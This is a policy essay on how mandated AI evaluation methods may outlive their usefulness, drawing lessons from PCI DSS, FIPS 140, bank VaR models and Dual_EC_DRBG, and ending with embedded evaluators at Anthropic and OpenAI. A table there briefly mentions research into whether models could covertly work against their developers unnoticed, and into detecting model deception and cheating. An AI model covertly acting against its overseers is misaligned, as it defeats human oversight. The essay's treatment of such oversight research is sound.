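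FIPS 140 checks were mostly sound but slower than the software they covered. Outside testing of AI models could have the same problem. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as enough time for most evaluations, so a developer that updates its model every month would have testers permanently at work on it. The Code deals with this by exempting models similar to an earlier safe one. Rather like the update stream for cloud providers, this exemption lets new versions come out without a wait, but nobody outside the company has tested them first.

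Dual_EC_DRBG was a bad choice from the start. An agency with an interest in the outcome supplied it, and the body that approved it lacked the expertise to judge it. Regulators who rely on developers to propose AI tests are in a similar position. Without hiding anything, a developer could recommend the tests on which its own models look safest, and a regulator with few specialists might not notice.

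### Warning signs

The cases suggest six features that make a mandated method more likely to outlast its usefulness. These are inferences from a handful of cases that all went badly, and nobody has checked how often the same features appear in mandates that worked.

- The text fixes a number or a method. PCI DSS fixed 90 days, and NIST fixed the constants that certified products had to use in Dual_EC_DRBG.
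- A certificate has value in itself. Federal agencies need certified encryption, and some buyers of certified devices reportedly switch the certified settings off.
- The organisation under assessment pays the assessor. Merchants hire their PCI DSS assessors, and vendors hire their FIPS 140 laboratories.
- Improving has a cost. A module lost its certificate when its vendor patched it, and a bank whose VaR model reacted faster to turmoil faced a higher capital charge at the worst time.
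- People explain failures away as non-compliance. Visa did this after card thefts, and some of FISMA's defenders did it for the law.
- Nobody has to act on bad news. The researchers who found flaws in PCI DSS could find no clear process for reporting them, and inspectors general warned the Office of Personnel Management about its security for years before it discovered the theft of its files.

Only the fixed text appears in all five cases. The other factors help explain particular failures, but a method can become fixed without them. For example, a federal agency can't replace its inspector general with a more lenient one, as a merchant can with its assessor, yet the FISMA paperwork lasted for years.

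### The signs in current AI law

The table applies the warning signs to the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, the Illinois law and the California laws. California has a compulsory transparency law, SB 53, and a voluntary verification scheme under SB 813.

| Warning sign | EU | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or method fixed in the text | Present for the compute threshold, absent for tests | Present for the compute threshold, absent for tests | Present for the compute threshold, absent for tests |
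| Certificate with value in itself | Undecided | Undecided | Present in the voluntary scheme |
| Assessor paid by the assessed | Undecided | Present | Absent from SB 53, present in the voluntary scheme |
| Cost of improving | Present | Present | Present |
| Failures explained away as non-compliance | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| No duty to act on bad findings | Undecided | Present | Probably present |

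The EU has nothing yet that works like a FIPS 140 certificate. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission points providers to the Code of Practice, which does not carry the presumption of compliance that a standard would. In Illinois, customers and insurers may come to treat a clean audit report as a certificate. In California, verification already has a value of its own, because an audit that follows a recognised standard can count as evidence in a lawsuit.

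The warning sign about payment is clearest in Illinois, where the developer chooses and pays the auditor. California and New York have no equivalent audit duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the arrangements the Star Tribune described for PCI DSS, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year. In the EU, providers find their own outside evaluators, but the Commission can also run its own tests.

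All three regimes discourage developers from improving their tests. The main reason is that a better test for dangerous abilities tends to produce a higher score, and a higher score obliges the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. That has little to do with how the laws are drafted, but the laws add some smaller deterrents. Illinois can fine a company for breaking the company's own framework, so each extra test it promises exposes it to another possible fine. In the EU, a provider that moves to a harder benchmark may find that its new model is well ahead of the old one, and so lose its exemption from outside testing.

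It is too early to know whether people will blame AI failures on non-compliance. That excuse will be easy to make in Illinois, where audits focus on whether developers kept their promises. But violations may be harder to find than under PCI DSS, which contains so many rules that investigators can nearly always find a broken one. An AI developer writes its own framework and can keep it short. If a company with a clean audit causes a disaster, the framework itself will be the obvious thing to blame.

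The Illinois law is weakest on what happens after an audit. Under the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials must review incident reports, but the law doesn't require any response to an audit, however bad the findings. The attorney general can sue over a violation but doesn't have to. California's duties are probably similar, since McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes the two states' laws as closely aligned apart from the audit. The European Commission can act on what it finds, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It is still unclear how it will use that power when a test itself looks inadequate.

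### The compute threshold

The clearest fixed number in AI law is the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. It determines who has to evaluate their models, but not how. It is still a useful example because the AI Act also contains a better definition. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That definition adjusts as the technology advances, while the threshold in *Article 51*, above which the law presumes that a model has such capabilities, stays fixed.

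The number of models above the line has grown quickly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put it at around 20 in early 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, had identified 33 by about the middle of the year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated from past releases to predict 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Not all of these would fall under the Act, but the experts who drafted the safety part of the Code had assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

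The higher threshold of 10^26 in Illinois and California delays growth in the number of covered models by only a few years. The first model thought to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

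A threshold can also miss models that matter. According to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the 10^26 line. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to build a highly capable model below the line:

- fine-tune a smaller model that already exists
- reuse components from other models
- expand an existing model
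- spend far more computing power when the model answers a question

*Beyond Training* compares existing threshold rules and finds that none counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions. Illinois closes part of the gap by adding up the computing power used for the original training, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 4 × 10^25 to refine would count as 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The total would still leave out the computing power a model uses to work longer on each question, even if that makes it more capable.

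Outsiders also can't easily tell which models cross the threshold. Developers often don't publish a model's training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it, sometimes from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The true value for a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore easily be anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.3 × 10^25. Epoch AI listed 22 more models that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out being above it.

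The Commission has always been able to change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. The Code's drafters asked it to use this power in July 2025. The same month, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states in September. In October, the Commission's research centre published a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, that proposed regular reviews of the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Yet in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026)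 reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update.

Changing the number is hard partly because it changes who bears the costs. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Disputes over capital similarly delayed the replacement of VaR.

The threshold is less rigid than the 90-day password rule. Providers can contest the presumption it creates, though the drafters thought the Commission needed a faster and more reliable procedure for this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Setting the threshold too low does fairly mild harm, since it mainly burdens companies whose models pose little systemic risk, but it could still take supervisors' time away from riskier models. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday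 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If half of the 165 models forecast for 2028 came under the rules, each person in a unit that size would have more than two to follow.

Replacing the compute threshold with a test could make matters worse. Another study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores on a diverse set of existing benchmarks into a single measure of capability. That would be closer to the Act's definition, but ordinary benchmarks can go out of date faster than a compute threshold. Somebody would have to keep replacing them, and the law would then specify tests as well as a number.

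### Lessons from procurement and auditing

Other writers have drawn more hopeful conclusions from some of the same history. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, treats federal cybersecurity purchasing as a model for AI. The US government spends more than $760 billion a year on contracts, and suppliers that meet its security requirements often apply them to the rest of their business.

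The Department of Defense at first let contractors declare that they met its security requirements. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were missing many of the controls, including some of the most basic. The department then proposed a programme of outside assessments for 221,286 suppliers. After complaints about the burden, it cut the number that needed an outside assessment to 78,085. Officials estimated that an outside assessment would cost a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment.

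Schoemaker concludes that the government should sort AI systems by risk and audit only the riskier ones. He says it could use private auditors to make up for its shortage of skilled staff, as long as officials make the final decision. This is sensible advice, and it would fill a gap in the Illinois law, which doesn't specify what follows a bad audit. But his evidence that purchasing rules work is mostly that they spread security frameworks widely. Federal agencies had accredited 95% of their systems by 2009, and that figure was a poor measure of how secure the systems were. Wide adoption also makes a poor method more harmful, because a weak AI test that the government required of its suppliers would soon spread to their other customers.

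*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) examines auditing in fields such as finance and consumer products. It argues for outside audits of the leading AI companies with deep access to confidential information, and warns that audits could become "a checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, but many of the lessons they draw would make auditors' work harder.

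They want rules that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company. They think auditors should choose the measures, though a company might prefer that they confirm its choice. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

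Their most original recommendation is that each finding should list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when they stop being true, because a finding that was accurate when the auditor signed it may mislead within days or weeks. Few of the older certificates worked like this. Target still held its PCI DSS certificate while thieves were copying card numbers from its tills. Illinois meets only some of these recommendations. It has dealt with the crudest conflicts of interest, but no one supervises the auditors, and audits are annual.

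### Where the comparison breaks down

AI differs from the older cases in several ways that should help. First, regulators have few companies to deal with. PCI DSS had to work for millions of merchants, most of them without security staff, which is a good reason to write simple rules. A regulator can discuss test methods individually with a dozen or so AI developers. But replacing VaR in the Basel rules has taken decades, even though relatively few large banks used their own models for trading capital and supervisors knew them well.

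The people who test AI models are also unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and organisations such as METR publish detailed criticism of test methods. NIST had no comparable expertise when it relied on the NSA's assurances about Dual_EC_DRBG. But the British institute has no regulations to enforce, while the EU has regulations and only a small unit. The drafters of the Code wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and, according to the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody in the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier. Evaluators who know that a test is obsolete can't help much if the officials who have to act on that knowledge work elsewhere and have little time.

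The main difference is that most AI rules leave the method open. That would have prevented several of the older failures, but FISMA also left most technical choices to agencies, and the White House budget office added the paperwork later. The EU has already begun to add similar detail. One of the Code's commitments requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks within the company. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turned that commitment into a set of priorities and a detailed checklist. The checklist is a recommendation and does not cover capability tests. But a provider that wants to avoid trouble with regulators will probably follow it, and a similar document about evaluations would have much the same effect.

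Formal standards are further off. European standards bodies have missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk AI systems and had published only one by October 2026, so regulators have some time before a particular test gains legal force in Europe. The first Illinois audits, in 2028, may come sooner.

Faster change shortens the useful life of any test, so a six-year delay would do more damage than it did to password rules. But faster change also makes some failures easier to spot. Researchers needed thousands of old passwords to show that expiry offered little protection, whereas anyone can see that a benchmark has stopped working once every new model scores 97%. Poor elicitation is harder to see, because only someone with access to the model can find out whether the testers gave up too early.

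## Rules that let a method be replaced

Bank regulators, card companies and NIST have all written rules that leave room for a better method. Some let a firm substitute its own method, some require it to question the method it uses, and some set a date after which that method no longer counts. AI developers have recently begun bringing outside assessors into the company, where they can change their tests as they go.

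### Equivalent alternatives

Version 4 of PCI DSS gives firms two ways to meet most of its requirements. A firm can do what the text says (the defined approach) or design its own control to meet the objective printed beside the requirement (the customised approach). The customised approach is for firms that choose to meet the requirement differently, as the PCI Security Standards Council explains. Firms that cannot comply because of some constraint can still use the older compensating controls.

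Guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council and the text of the standard on WithPCI, an unofficial reference site, set out what a firm has to do:

1. Design the control and document how it meets the objective.
2. Write a risk analysis showing that the control protects card data at least as well as the defined requirement would.
3. Have senior managers approve the evidence, and repeat the analysis at least once every 12 months.
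4. Let an outside assessor test the control. The assessor has to work out how, because the standard's ready-made procedures cover only the defined approach.

Suppose a retailer wants to drop 90-day password changes on a system that uses passwords alone. It could propose longer passwords, a check against lists of stolen ones and alerts for unusual logins. It would then have to show that these protect the system at least as well as regular changes do. The North Carolina study of password expiry makes that fairly easy to argue. The rule permits the better method, but the retailer would have to repeat the analysis every year, while leaving the 90-day setting on takes no effort.

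Comparing a control with the defined requirement also keeps the old method as the standard, so it gets no credit for reducing a risk that the original rule ignored.

Smaller firms mostly cannot use the customised approach, because organisations that assess themselves have to follow the defined requirements (Ground Labs, *The Customized Approach means you can avoid some controls*). This is probably sensible, because a corner shop has nobody to write a risk analysis, and the Council recommends the approach for firms with strong risk management.

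It is hard to tell how many firms use the customised approach. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that assessors mark each use in the compliance report, but those reports are private. A later council notice introducing further guidance on compensating controls and the customised approach calls them "often misunderstood", which gives little reason to think either is routine.

An AI rule built this way would need a way to show that one test is as informative as another, which the EU Code's recital on alternative means does not provide. One possibility is to run both tests on the same older models. A new hacking test should flag every model the old one flagged and distinguish between models that the old one scored alike. The developer would need to keep its old models available, and a regulator would need staff who could interpret the results.

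### Models that the firm chooses

Bank capital rules gave firms more freedom than PCI DSS does, because a bank could build its own VaR model and change it with its supervisor's approval. JPMorgan's experience in 2012 shows how a bank can misuse the freedom to change a model, even one it uses for internal limits.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. One of its traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his bets were big enough to move the market. The portfolio repeatedly broke the bank's risk limits. In a passage that Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) reproduces, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports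 that staff largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. It also reports that traders, analysts and risk staff attacked the accuracy of the measures and proposed changes that would lower the results.

In January 2012 the office adopted a new VaR model. It cut the calculated risk by 50%, according to a summary of the Senate's findings in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The bank withdrew the model in May, after the trades had become a scandal, and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

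An arithmetic mistake may have caused part of the drop. To measure how much a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but a spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the correct figure is 4/102, or 3.9%, but the spreadsheet would give 4/204, or 2.0%. The bank's own investigators thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, though they could not say how much this had lowered the VaR.

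The bank had reviewers whose job was to catch such problems. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the inquiry's findings that the model ran on a chain of spreadsheets that someone filled in by copying and pasting, and that the modeller reported to a trader. In an email of 23 January, the trader told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result.

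The bank had some reason to change the model, because its analysts had concluded that the old one overstated risk, as other large banks' models had before mid-2007. An honest request for a less cautious model can therefore look the same as a self-serving one. Keeping the old model might not have stopped the traders either, since staff were already raising limits when it showed a breach.

Outsiders heard about the change late. JPMorgan later told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had not needed to disclose the change before May because it had reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report, according to a press report reposted by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules. By spring 2013, the bank was on at least its fourth model for the same portfolio since January 2012, according to another report on the group's site.

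An AI developer that replaces one biology test with another could lower its measured risk in the same way. California's SB 53 would require it to explain a change to its framework promptly, which is better than what JPMorgan's investors got. But a developer can give a plausible reason for a bad change. Running the old and new tests on the same model and publishing both results would reveal more. If JPMorgan had reported VaR under both its old and new models for a few months, anyone could have seen that the new model halved the figure.

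### A duty to challenge the model

In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan changed its model, the Federal Reserve and the OCC published SR 11-7, guidance meant to prevent this kind of failure. It covered how to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that people misuse it. The regulators asked banks to subject every important model to "effective challenge", without telling them which model to use.

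The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea that objective experts should examine a model critically from its development onwards. These experts need enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get the model changed. They should check whether its assumptions make sense, how its predictions compare with actual outcomes, and whether it still works as markets and products change. If its performance falls outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it.

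JPMorgan's reviewers met some of these conditions. They were a separate group, but a trader could still get others to pressure them. Whether a duty to challenge works therefore depends on what happens to reviewers who object.

Banks and examiners can apply guidance rigidly even when it prescribes no methods. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to" require small community banks to validate their models every year, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Some banks or examiners had presumably thought it required annual validation.

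The 2026 version is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", and they planned to ask banks separately about their use of AI. Although rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe a method, it does not justify exempting a model from challenge, because banks can be required to challenge their models without being told which method to use.

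In an AI company, effective challenge could mean a second team whose job is to prove the first team's reassuring result wrong. It would have its own budget for elicitation and get credit for every dangerous task it got the model to complete. The guidance on comparing predictions with outcomes would transfer less well, because AI evaluations have so few outcomes to check against.

### Retirement dates

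NIST often announces years ahead when it will stop approving an algorithm. It typically deprecates the algorithm first, meaning agencies may still use it but accept some risk, and later disallows it for protecting new data. The payment card industry did something similar with early TLS.

| Method | First end date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024-bit RSA signatures | End of 2010, set in 2005 | NIST allowed them until the end of 2013 |
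| Triple DES encryption | End of 2023, set in 2019 | NIST kept the date |
| SHA-1, a hash function | End of 2030, set in 2022 | Pending |
| SSL and early TLS for card payments | June 2016, set in 2015 | The Council moved the date to June 2018 |

Waiting until 2030 is slow, since cryptographers published a serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005. But NIST stopped approving SHA-1 for new digital signatures, the most exposed use, after 2013.

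Retirement dates slip when many organisations have to replace equipment at once, and each has an interest in waiting to see whether the others will be ready. But the dates still help, because an ordinary mandate continues until somebody with authority ends it. To keep a method past its end date, somebody has to decide to extend it, announce the decision and usually give a reason, as the Council did for TLS.

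An expiry condition would suit AI tests better than an expiry date because nobody can predict how long a test will stay useful. For example, a rule could require regulators to stop accepting a hacking test as evidence that a model is harmless once any model on the market passes 80% of it.

A test could lapse before anyone has built its replacement. NIST had already approved alternatives when it dropped Dual_EC_DRBG, but a regulator that accepts only one test for biological weapons risk would have to choose between an obsolete test and no test. It could avoid this by accepting several tests for each risk from the start, although developers would then tend to pick the easiest.

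### Oversight of the auditors

Auditors who choose their own methods can keep them up to date, but companies can then shop for a lenient auditor. A detailed standard would limit this but make each auditor's methods slower to change. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid both problems by standardising the process, the contract terms and the report format while leaving specific methods to the auditor. They would also let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and require waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

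Their paper defines four assurance levels, based on how far an auditor had to trust the company. At the first level, which is the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and looks at the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper says neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

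Publishing an audit's level would make a soft audit easier to spot, because readers could not mistake a first-level report for a second-level one. It wouldn't help them tell a lenient first-level auditor from a strict one. For that, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body whose standards would need the government's final approval. It also recommends that companies, insurers and philanthropists pay for public assessments of how good the audits are.

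Its model, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has been slow to replace old standards. The board adopted the accounting profession's existing standards as interim rules in 2003 and was still replacing some of them in 2024. Final government approval gives a standard legitimacy but adds further delay. The body would probably do least harm if its binding standards covered conflicts of interest, access and reporting, where good practice changes slowly, and left test methods to guidance.

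The paper also proposes legal protection for good-faith auditors, on condition that they follow established best practices. This could erode freedom of method, because an auditor worried about a lawsuit would have a reason to use the established test even after finding a better one.

### Assessors inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's own controls. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over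 one month, with access to their most capable internal models, and did not tie the assessment to any release.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR's access rests on an agreement with the company. Legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight either, as the OCC had dozens of examiners stationed at JPMorgan in 2012.

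An evaluator with this kind of access can question a developer's judgement as well as its paperwork. In May, before the new arrangement, METR (2026) publicly found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own procedure could easily have missed this.

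Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove confidential information. The first large assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered and describe in general terms what was missing.

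A British parliamentary committee asked why so much was missing from METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that the information could help other AI developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI. Readers have to trust this finding, much as buyers trust a FIPS 140 certificate. METR's reputation is a better basis for trust than a paid laboratory's approval, but outsiders still cannot repeat the work.

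OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, and the four organisations involved have quite different terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access limited to the agreed scope |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
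| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, handling conflicts of interest and delaying publication. The terms the assessors have disclosed are more informative. Under those quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this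 right to describe its own limits as essential to the agreement.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes the usual incentive to please a client. But OpenAI approves which of its staff may take part and decides on requests for more access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also discloses that Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be its most capable. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full report.

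Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. Both points are fair. The programme falls short of Altman's promise, but it gives outsiders records that none of the laws described earlier would have required OpenAI to share.

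Embedded assessors can drop an outdated test the same day, which no certificate scheme allows. But their findings are harder to compare, because each team makes its own judgement of one company. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A small shared set of repeatable tests, with embedded assessors free to go beyond it, would give regulators a figure they could compare across companies without making it the only evidence.

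### Matching designs to warning signs

Each of the six warning signs has at least a partial remedy among these designs, though some of the remedies are expensive.

| Warning sign | Design that helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text fixes a number or method | Equivalent alternatives, or tests that lapse on a stated condition | Firms must prove equivalence, and a test may lapse before its replacement is ready |
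| Certificate has value in itself | Audit findings that expire, with a stated level of assurance | More frequent audits and less certainty for buyers |
| Assessed organisation pays the assessor | Oversight of auditors, or assessors who take no payment | Somebody else has to pay, and the overseer's own standards can age |
| Improving has a cost | Publishing old and new results side by side | Extra testing |
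| People blame failures on non-compliance | A duty to compare predictions with outcomes | Needs incident records that are mostly missing for AI |
| Nobody has to act on bad news | Challengers with the standing to force a change | Companies give up some control, and regulators have to enforce it |

Publishing both results discourages a developer from switching to an easier test, but gives it no reason to adopt a harder one. If a harder test is likely to delay a profitable release, someone other than the developer must be able to choose it. Embedded assessors come closest to having that power, but whatever power they have currently depends on the company's consent.
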